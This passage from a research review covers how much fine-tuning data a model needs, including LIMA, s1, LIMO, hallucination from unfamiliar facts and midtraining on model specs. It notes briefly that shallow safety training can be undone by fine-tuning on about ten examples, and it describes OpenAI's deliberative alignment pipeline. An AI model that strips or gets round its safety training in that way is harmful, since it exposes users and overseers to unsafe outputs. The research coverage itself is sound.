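| Multi-hop questions | Preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred a model that got about six problems in seven wrong. Training on LIMA had taught it to write like a helpful assistant, while GSM8K's solutions are terse chains of sub-questions and sums. The judge favoured the more accurate model on multi-hop questions, but the GSM8K result still makes LIMA's win rates much weaker evidence of its abilities.

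### A hundred facts from after the cutoff

Another part of the hypothesis is that knowledge comes from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. Each event has a direct question and a multi-hop one. For example, the direct question might be which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multi-hop question might be who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

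The researchers first trained only one of the two copies of the model in multi-hop reasoning, using 2,700 older questions. They then supplied the news, either by fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| How the model got the news | Direct: no practice | Direct: with practice | Multi-hop: no practice | Multi-hop: with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
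| No news supplied | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| Event in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

The direct questions after fine-tuning mostly test memory, because the model had trained on those questions. The multi-hop questions are more informative, because the model had to combine a new fact with an old one. The multi-hop scores show that fine-tuning can add usable knowledge, which rules out the strictest reading of the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining, which allows for some new facts, and it is uncontroversial that a model can memorise a hundred sentences. Fine-tuning was also a poor way to teach the model about the events. The practised model did better with the event in its prompt, and invented details about the events remained a major source of error.

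### Measuring the superficial share

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues trained only the base model's output layer to match the aligned model's probabilities, and froze everything else. This training can change which tokens the model favors, but not how it processes the text before the output layer. They define whatever the model gains from this training as superficial.

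For Llama 2 at two sizes, the new output layer alone removed all the unsafe and toxic responses that the tests detected, just as full alignment did. It recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness on average, and 58% of the improvement on GSM8K. One bakery problem illustrates the remaining gap. The base model added three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out each item correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The aligned model gave the correct total, $694. This one-digit difference would barely change a count of shifted tokens.

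The example also shows that style is hard to separate from reasoning. A more orderly opening led the model to multiply before it added, which improved its arithmetic.

The safety result suggests that much of the safety training in these models is shallow and leaves their underlying abilities unchanged. This fits earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can undo that training. Reattaching the new output layer to a model damaged in this way restored 88% of the alignment effect. However, not every small dataset will make a model safe. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B base model on LIMA's examples, its average harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the official chat model.

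### Counting the bits

Few examples, small weight changes and short prompts all seem to support the hypothesis, but it is hard to compare a thousand examples with a retrained output layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them all on one scale by treating each as a computer program. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score *d*, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

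C(T at score *d* | model) = the smallest length of any program P such that P, with access to the model, scores at least *d* on T

The program is a Python script and any data it contains. The model's weights and the standard software libraries don't count toward its length. A script can contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, or it can contain a ready-made set of weight changes or a prompt. In each case, the program's length in bits measures how much information someone has to add to the model.

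The model's probabilities help compress the examples and prompts. Text to which the model gives probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so likelier text takes fewer bits. In the invented example of Tanzania's capital, "It is Dodoma." would take about 8.4 bits before fine-tuning and 1.4 bits after it.

Without any added program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it only to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. Following precise instructions took more information, and the best scores required slightly over 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The best very short programs were prompts, the best medium-length ones were small sets of training examples, and the best long ones were weight changes.

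Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on models that their developers had already fully post-trained. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This would explain why developers use large datasets even if the hypothesis is broadly true, because users shouldn't have to find the right program for every task. However, some of the drop occurred simply because the post-training data included the training sets for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the smaller SmolLM3.

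This work shows that a model that fails most GSM8K problems can still have nearly everything it needs to solve them, since 545 bytes are far too few to teach it arithmetic and English. A low score after LIMA's training is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues is different because the new definition changes the question. The hypothesis is now that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so accuracy that keeps rising with more data no longer counts against the hypothesis. A program's length also doesn't show whether the information it adds is new. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, but a model that never saw it in pretraining can't supply it. The measured lengths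 are only upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure based on the course of training instead. They add up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the finished model's total loss on the same number of new examples. Suppose the losses on five training examples are 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model's loss on each new example is 1 bit. The model has then absorbed 12 − 5 = 7 bits of general information. A large improvement should take few bits if training brings out an existing ability, and many if it teaches a new one. So far they have supported this with proofs and toy models, which can't show how much of a real assistant's training teaches new abilities.

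The answer probably varies from one case of fine-tuning to another. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Whether this happens depends on the demonstrations and the model, so the training method alone doesn't determine it.

### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

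Demonstrations can also do harm when they contain facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S base model. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact was "unknown" if none of the answers was right. They divided the other facts into three levels by how reliably the model answered correctly.

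They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at test questions about other facts, including ones it had known. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

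For a dataset in which the model already knows half the examples, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. Stopping training early avoided most of the loss of accuracy, as did removing the unknown examples.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of all questions. Correct answers therefore fell from 43.0% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

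Gekhman and colleagues read their results as mostly supporting the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the model had difficulty learning new facts. But they noted that training worked best on facts the model got right only some of the time, giving 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts it always got right. If fine-tuning taught only a format, the choice of facts should have made no difference.

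Later researchers have confirmed the harm and looked for its cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model invented places in real countries. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points from its peak after a million realistic names, but by no more than four after a million codes. Another possible explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, but if that were the whole cause, the codes should have done as much damage as the realistic names.

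Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as its teacher. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then penalised the model during the rest of training when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. In their main experiment, accuracy on facts the model had known fell by about 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning and about 2 with self-distillation, and the self-distilled model learned nearly as many new facts. When they trained on 15,000 Alpaca examples, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering the win rate.

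Overwriting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts of one kind, such as where a place is, also hurt answers to quite different questions, such as who founded a company. The experiment with invented places tested only one kind of fact. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the content of demonstrations affects how readily a model guesses.

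The study used 3,468 ordinary assistant conversations and the base model Qwen3-4B. A stronger model split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to no more than two contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. The stronger model then rewrote the responses to remove the unknown claims, or replaced a response with a refusal if too little of it remained.

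When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original responses refused four times, and evidence supported 36.0% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten responses refused 252 times, and evidence supported 56.2% of its claims. Much of this improvement came from saying less, since it made about half as many supported claims (2,561 against 5,061). Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was only 0.9 points lower.

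The rewritten data contained more refusals, which alone might have caused the change. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three more models with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, varying only the share of known claims in the other responses.

| Known claims in training | Refusals in 500 biographies | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
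| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims refused far more often than the other two, although all three had seen the same number of refusals. Half the unknown claims were enough to cause nearly all the damage, whereas Gekhman and colleagues saw a steady decline. The exact shape of the effect is uncertain because the responses also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, and this was a single model and dataset.

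A correct, well-written demonstration can therefore be bad for a model that doesn't know the facts in it, though it may suit a stronger model. More data of the usual kind doesn't solve this. When Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the far larger Tülu 3 mixture, evidence supported only 34.4% of the claims in the biographies it wrote, slightly less than with the original 3,468 conversations.

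## How many worked solutions does a model need to learn to reason?

The demonstrations discussed so far mostly go straight to an answer. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to write a long reasoning trace first, in which the model tries an approach, checks it, and often drops it for another. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, learned this mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which takes a lot of computing power. Distilling such a model's traces into another model takes less. This reopened the argument about LIMA, now for a skill that researchers could test by marking answers right or wrong.

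Much of the evidence comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each year's two exams contain 30 questions in total, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### A thousand traces for contest mathematics

Muennighoff and colleagues released *s1* at the start of 2025. They gathered 59,000 questions, mostly mathematics, with traces from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. After removing badly formatted examples, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve. They then sampled across subject areas, favouring longer traces, until they had 1,000 questions. A later release replaced the traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1.

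Days later, Ye and colleagues published *LIMO* ("Less Is More for Reasoning"). They searched a much larger pool for problems that strong models solved only occasionally. They then rated candidate solutions, most of them from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, on how fully they explained their steps, checked them and explored alternatives. The first version of the paper used 817 examples and the revised version used 800. The two versions report different scores, so later papers sometimes mix figures from both.

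Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) compares several of the resulting scores, and the table below adds LIMO's own.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| OpenThoughts, first version | 114,000 | 50.2% |
| s1, full pool | 59,000 | 53.3% |
| s1, selected | 1,000 | 56.7% |
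| LIMO, first version | 817 | 57.1% |
| LIMO, revised | 800 | 63.3% |

The model trained on s1's thousand selected examples beat the one trained on the full pool by a single question, and only with budget forcing, a technique that appends the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop, so that it keeps reasoning. In s1's own like-for-like comparison, the selected thousand scored 50.0% and the full pool 53.3%. A random thousand scored 36.7%, four questions fewer than the selected set. So s1 showed that a well-chosen thousand can roughly match 59,000 with a small fraction of the training compute, which is impressive, but it did not show that less data was better.

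Scores on so few questions are also very noisy. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that small benchmarks limit how small a difference such comparisons can detect. A score of 55% on 30 questions has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A model's answers also change between attempts. The strongest model in one of Hariri and colleagues' experiments answered correctly 75.6% of the time on 120 contest questions, but got only 43.3% of the questions right on every one of 80 attempts. Evaluation methods differ too. The untrained Qwen model scored 26.7% in s1's tests, ten points higher than in LIMO's.

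The NuminaMath row mainly compares two kinds of solution rather than large and small datasets. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples made the model worse, but their solutions are short and contain none of the checking and backtracking in R1's traces.

The starting model matters at least as much. LIMO's central hypothesis is that a few examples suffice only when the model has already learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and Qwen2.5's training included a large amount of mathematics. When Ye and colleagues used the same data to fine-tune an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5, it scored only about 10% on AIME. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LIMO's 817 examples. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, rose from 49.1% to 56.5%, whereas LIMO's own model scored about 95%.

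The count of a thousand also leaves out the teacher's own training. DeepSeek-R1 had practised on a vast number of problems before it wrote any of these traces. These results therefore show how few examples a model with a strong grounding in mathematics needs to pick up another model's way of working, but they provide little evidence of how much training it takes to develop that way of working in the first place.

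### Seventy-eight recordings of an agent

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with LIMO, then made the same claim about agents. Its dataset combined 60 requests from professional developers and researchers with 18 that GPT-5 wrote from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students worked through each request with GPT-5 in a command-line environment, trying again until they succeeded. They recorded the model's reasoning, its tool use, the results and the human feedback.

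These 78 recordings average 42,400 tokens each, for a total of about 3.3 million, more than four times as many as in LIMA's thousand examples. Xiao and colleagues used them to fine-tune GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, and trained other copies on three public datasets for comparison. They tested the models on AgencyBench, which has ten long tasks in software development and research.

| Training data for GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench score |
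|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |
| AFM-CodeAgent | 10,000 | 47.8 |
| AFM-WebAgent | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2 |

The paper's headline figure is a 53.7% relative improvement over the model trained on 10,000 examples, which is a still-large difference of 25.7 points. But two of the three comparison datasets, including the one with only 260 examples, made GLM-4.5 worse, so they were probably a poor match for the test regardless of size.

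LIMI's data, by contrast, very closely matched AgencyBench, covering the same two kinds of work in the same environment. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build the board game Gomoku in stages, from a simple board to an expert computer opponent. LIMI's example of a rich user query also asks for a staged Gomoku game with an expert opponent. If that query was in the training data, the task was hardly new to the model.

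Xiao and colleagues also tested both models on seven other measures of coding and tool use, without the command-line environment. LIMI averaged 50.0 and the original GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7. Training on the 78 recordings evidently made a capable model work much better in one setting, but it seems to have had only a small effect on the model's general ability as an agent.

### Scaling up

Guha and colleagues tried to improve large datasets instead. For *OpenThoughts*, published in June 2025, they ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the steps of a data recipe, including where to find questions, how to mix the sources, which questions to keep, how many traces to collect for each, whether to filter the answers, and which teacher to use. They varied one step at a time, usually fine-tuning the same model on about 31,600 examples for each option, and carried the best choice forward to the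 next step.

Several of the results were unexpected. A few good sources of questions worked better than a wide mixture. Collecting 16 traces per question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. Discarding traces with doubtful answers did not clearly help. The strongest available model was not the best teacher. The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples but far fewer distinct questions, because the same question can appear with several traces.

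Li and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training it on three sizes of this dataset. The benchmarks include GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

| OpenThoughts3 examples | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7% | 34.1% | 56.5% |
| 10,000 | 83.2% | 34.7% | 59.1% |
| 100,000 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 62.8% |
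| 1.2 million | 91.2% | 46.9% | 59.1% |

Mathematics scores improved most with the first 10,000 examples, while science scores hardly improved until the model had trained on many more. The last million or so examples lowered the MMLU-Pro score, perhaps because the dataset is mostly mathematics and code. The right amount of data therefore depends on which ability one wants to improve, even for the same model and dataset.

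*NaturalThoughts* compares selected and random traces directly. Li and colleagues took questions from a pool of 2.8 million across many subjects and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random samples and on three kinds of selected sample:

- long traces
- traces that used a good variety of reasoning strategies, such as checking a result or backtracking
- questions on which R1 disagreed with a model that does not write long traces, which suggests that the question is hard

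The table averages the scores on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. The model averaged 36.9 before training.

| Examples | Random | Long traces | Varied strategies | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.7 | – | – | – |
| 10,000 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| 100,000 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| 500,000 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 51.6 |

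The first thousand random examples added 7.8 points and the next 499,000 added 8.8. Both sides can cite this result, because a small set produced nearly half the gain, but scores were still rising at half a million examples, much as the power law for fine-tuning data would suggest.

Selection raised scores by about one or two points at most dataset sizes, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 random examples raised them by almost four. At 500,000 examples, selection by disagreement did worse than random choice. A model trained on a random thousand examples from *NaturalThoughts* did better than the one trained on LIMO, which averaged 42.4 on the same four benchmarks, and about as well as the one trained on s1's thousand, which averaged 44.9. This isn't a fair test of LIMO's and s1's selection for mathematics, because two of the four benchmarks cover a very wide range of subjects.

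The stronger starting model gained less from the extra data. Increasing the number of random examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the average for Llama-3.3-70B by 3.0 points, compared with 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Some examples may not need worked solutions. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept R1's full trace only for questions on which the two models disagreed, and trained on just R1's final response for the rest. With traces for only 36% of the examples, the model scored 38.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 37.6% when every example had one. The difference is small compared with the measurement error, but leaving out nearly two thirds of the traces did not visibly lower the score.

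### The problems that small sets don't reach

An average score can hide which questions the extra examples help with. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (April 2025), Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME questions into four levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 500 to 1,000 traces was enough for it to solve most of the medium questions. The scores below, averaged over eight attempts, show a different pattern for the hard questions.

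| Training examples | Accuracy on hard AIME questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | 47.9% |
| 1 million (OpenThoughts2) | 64.9% |

The model trained on 10,000 examples beat the one trained on 114,000, so the source of the data mattered. But no small set came close to the million-example result, and Sun and colleagues found that careful curation gave small sets only a limited advantage. Accuracy on the hard questions seemed to level off at about 65%. None of the fine-tuned models made much progress on the extremely hard questions, which required unusual methods.

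This explains much of the disagreement. If a model that has only learned to work carefully can solve a large part of an exam, a thousand examples can produce an excellent overall score. The other hundreds of thousands of examples make a difference on the remaining questions, and a 30-question exam has only a few of those.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

Accuracy when a model reasons undisturbed is also weak evidence that its reasoning is robust. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested whether models could recover when someone else's misleading text appeared partway through their reasoning. This matters if several models are to work on a problem together, or if a human overseer is to redirect a model's reasoning.

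Researchers took problems that a model could already solve and cut off its reasoning at points ranging from the start to 80% of the way through. They then inserted the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about an unrelated problem and let the model continue. To succeed, it had to disregard the irrelevant text and return to the original question.

On mathematics problems that all 15 tested models could normally solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. LIMO-32B had the lowest rate, at 29.3%. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time, although it is far smaller than LIMO-32B and has a lower average on ordinary benchmarks (59.9% against 67.3%). When Li and Goyal kept the opening paragraph of the original reasoning, in which models usually restate the question, most models recovered much more often. LIMO-32B also improved but stayed below 60%.

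The small dataset is not the only possible cause. AM-Thinking-32B recovered only 33.4% of the time, despite training on 2.84 million examples and then with reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the data, Li and Goyal trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets: LIMO's 800 or so examples, another 600 difficult examples with long traces, about 8,000 ordinary examples, and a mixture of the ordinary examples and LIMO's.

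Recovery was very unpredictable in the models trained on small datasets, though not always worse. Checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) could have almost the same benchmark score but very different recovery rates. With the larger datasets, checkpoints with similar scores recovered about equally often. Developers usually pick a checkpoint by its benchmark score, so with a small dataset they could end up with a robust model or a fragile one by luck.

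Reinforcement learning improved recovery more than further fine-tuning did. In a separate experiment, it raised recovery by 15 to 29 points in two small models that had stopped benefiting from fine-tuning. Li and Goyal suggest this is because demonstrations of successful reasoning rarely show a model what to do after a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model for recovering from one.

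### A theory of when less is more

Dohmatob and colleagues tried to reconcile the two camps with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list *x* of *d* random numbers with a yes-or-no label. Three directions in that *d*-dimensional space define the problem:

- *w*\* is the truth. The correct label is the sign of *x*·*w*\*, the sum of the products of matching entries.
- *w*g is the generator, which labels the training data and may be slightly wrong.
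- *w*o is the selector, which decides what to keep and may also be wrong.

The generator's quality, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between *w*g and *w*\*. The selector's quality, ρ\*, is defined the same way, and 1 is a perfect score for either. A generator 18 degrees from *w*\* mislabels 18/180, or 10%, of examples.

The selector judges both correctness and difficulty. It keeps a labelled example (*x*, *y*) when two conditions hold:

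*y* = sign(*x*·*w*o) and |*x*·*w*o| ≤ α

The first condition holds when the selector agrees with the label. The second holds when the example is hard, meaning that it lies near the selector's boundary between yes and no. Reversing the inequality keeps the easy examples instead, and α sets how many examples are kept. The student, a linear classifier, then fits the kept examples by least squares.

The main result gives the student's error when the number of examples *n* and the dimension *d* are both large, with a fixed ratio between them:

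test error → (1/π) × arccos(|*m*₀| / √ν₀)

*m*₀ is the component of the student's vector along the true vector, and √ν₀ is the length of the student's vector, so *m*₀/√ν₀ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Both *m*₀ and ν₀ depend on *d*/*n*, on the quality of the generator and selector, on how well the generator and selector agree, and on which examples are kept. The formula can therefore show whether discarding data helps.

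It becomes much simpler when the labels and the selector are both perfect. If *m* examples survive, and *m* is larger than *d*, then without regularisation it reduces to

tan²(π × error) = *K* × *d* / (*m* − *d*)

The constant *K* is 0.571 when the student trains on everything and 0.0504 when it trains on the hardest half. Examples near the boundary pin down its direction far more precisely, so *K* falls by a factor of eleven. The price is that *m* is halved. With *d* = 100, there is a case on each side of the threshold:

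- With 1,000 examples, keeping them all gives 0.571 × 100/900 = 0.063, an error of 7.9%. Keeping the hardest 500 gives 0.0504 × 100/400 = 0.0126, an error of 3.6%.
- With 210 examples, keeping them all gives 0.571 × 100/110 = 0.519, an error of 19.9%. Keeping the hardest 105 gives 0.0504 × 100/5 = 1.008, an error of 25.1%.

Dropping the easy half of the data hurts the student when there are fewer than about 221 examples, because it needs all the data, and helps when there are more. It helps because least squares shifts the fit to accommodate easy examples that the student would have gotten right anyway.

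A second theorem deals with imperfect labels, assuming a nearly perfect selector, unlimited data and a fixed fraction of examples to keep. It is best to keep the hardest examples if ρ is close to 1, and the easiest if ρ is below 1, because a slightly wrong generator makes its mistakes close to the true boundary, where the hard examples are. If the generator mislabels 10% of examples and the selector judges difficulty alone, the student has an error of 10% when trained on everything, 8.5% when trained on the hardest half and only 0.7% when trained on the easiest half.

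Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a classifier to label and select its own training data. Keeping easy examples worked better when the classifier had first trained on 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better after training on 1.2 million.

### Does the theory explain the clash?

Dohmatob and colleagues apply their theory to contest mathematics by treating the starting language model as the generator. They argue that the model is strong on most AIME questions, so a small, hard dataset is best, as s1 and LIMO found, but that it is weak on the hardest questions, so more data is best, as Sun and colleagues found.

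This account doesn't quite follow from the mathematics. In the model, the generator is whatever labels the training data. In s1 and LIMO that was mainly Gemini or DeepSeek-R1, not the Qwen model being trained, and the paper itself describes R1 this way elsewhere. The second theorem compares ways of keeping the same fraction of the data and shows that, with a weak generator, it is better to keep the easy examples. It doesn't show that a weak generator calls for more data. In the example with 10% wrong labels, training on everything was the worst of the three options.

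In some of the paper's simulations with a poor generator, keeping all the data works best. Those simulations use an imperfect selector, so the selector's quality matters too. The settings stated for the case that favours a small, hard dataset are impossible. They make the generator and the selector both perfect but only half aligned with each other, when two perfect ones would both point in the direction of the truth. This may be a slip in the description, and the worked cases above don't depend on it.

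The most serious gap is that the student in the theory starts with no knowledge. LIMO argues that the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the difference between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 suggests that this is largely right. A reasoning trace also contains thousands of tokens and can teach several things at once, whereas each example in the theory has a single yes-or-no label. Nobody knows what value *d* has in a language model, so the theory can't predict whether 1,000 or 100,000 traces are enough to start discarding the easy ones.

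*NaturalThoughts* supports part of the theory. At 10,000 and 100,000 examples, harder questions worked better than random ones, as expected with a strong teacher. But 500,000 random examples still beat the best 100,000, so there was no sign of the crossover at which a smaller set wins outright. Either half a million was still too few, or that crossover doesn't exist for this kind of training. The theory is best taken as a proof that discarding good data can help in principle, and a reminder that the answer depends on how much data there is and how reliable its labels are.

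### Smaller sets in 2026

Researchers have since become better at building small datasets, at least within one subject. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SFTProbe, which estimates how useful a trace will be before the teacher finishes it. The teacher writes the first 100 tokens for each question, and the method slightly changes the student's weights, then measures the student's loss on those tokens. A high loss suggests a hard problem. The first 1,000 tokens then help to identify traces that would teach much the same thing. The teacher writes full solutions only for the questions that remain.

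With 5,000 mathematics examples chosen this way, a student matched OpenThinker-7B, which started from the same model but trained on 89,000 examples from the first OpenThoughts dataset. With 7,500, it did 2.5% better. Some of the gain may come from the teacher rather than the selection, because SFTProbe used QwQ-32B and the first OpenThoughts dataset used DeepSeek-R1.

The medical results are a better guide to how much selection itself contributes. Training on a thousand examples chosen by SFTProbe brought the model within 0.6 percentage points of training on the full 23,000-example dataset, closing 76% of the gap between a random thousand and the full set. So the random thousand was only about 2.5 points behind the full set. In physics, Jin and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on their test from 3.58 to 9.14 with 1,000 examples and to 9.76 with 5,000, but the gain from the extra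 4,000 is within the margin of error.

These student models each specialise in one subject. General-purpose models in 2026 still train on far larger mixtures. An average score on ordinary test questions wouldn't show whether a model trained on a small set still fails on the hardest problems, or whether its reasoning is easy to derail.

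## Do demonstrations that give their reasons align a model with less data?

A demonstration of good behaviour often leaves out the reasons for it, whereas a worked solution in mathematics shows how to reach the answer. Suppose an assistant in a training example declines to delete a colleague's files. It might have declined because the files belong to someone else, because the deletion is irreversible, or because it refuses all requests to delete things. The example doesn't determine which of these reasons the model learns, and each would lead to different behaviour in new situations.

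A developer can add varied examples to rule out wrong explanations for the demonstrated behavior one at a time. It might take less data to include the right explanation in the response, which makes it a grounded demonstration. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that in safety training, a model that sees only labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which uses data inefficiently.

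### Two values from the same cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) built a toy example of the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their demonstrations express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, favour American things, or just like the taste.

The researchers, working with Anthropic, wrote two model specs, documents that set out how a model should behave and why. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They then generated articles and other documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on each set. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

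The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Midtraining without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. The reasons in the documents apparently changed what the model learned from the demonstrations.

An independent group found this effect to be less dependable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to exclude the possibility that documents about America simply make a model more pro-American, whatever it trains on next. They therefore calculated how much more midtraining changes a model when the cheese conversations follow it:

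extra effect = (both − cheese only) − (midtraining only − neither)

To use invented figures, if a model gave pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither stage, 50% with midtraining only, 45% with the cheese stage only and 70% with both, the extra effect would be (70 − 45) − (50 − 40) = 15 percentage points. Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a clear positive effect in six of the twelve cases, a borderline one in another, and none in the other five. Llama showed it for America but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code, and they ran each case once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four runs. Even so, the toy result seems to depend heavily on the model.

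A developer who reads only a value's written description also has little chance of foreseeing how training on it will affect a model's adherence to other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's model spec, and measured how their adherence to other values shifted. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted these shifts (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values predicted them better (0.45).

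### Writing the policy into the reasoning

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models, was an early attempt to put reasons into safety demonstrations. The fine-tuning stage works as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it adds the text of the relevant safety policy and has the model write a reasoning trace and an answer.
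3. A second model that can see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left.

In the fourth step, the model learns the policy. The reasoning traces refer to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model can only reproduce the traces by remembering the rules. Reinforcement learning follows this step. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than rival models did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety demonstrations, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the demonstrations.

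### Teaching Claude Why

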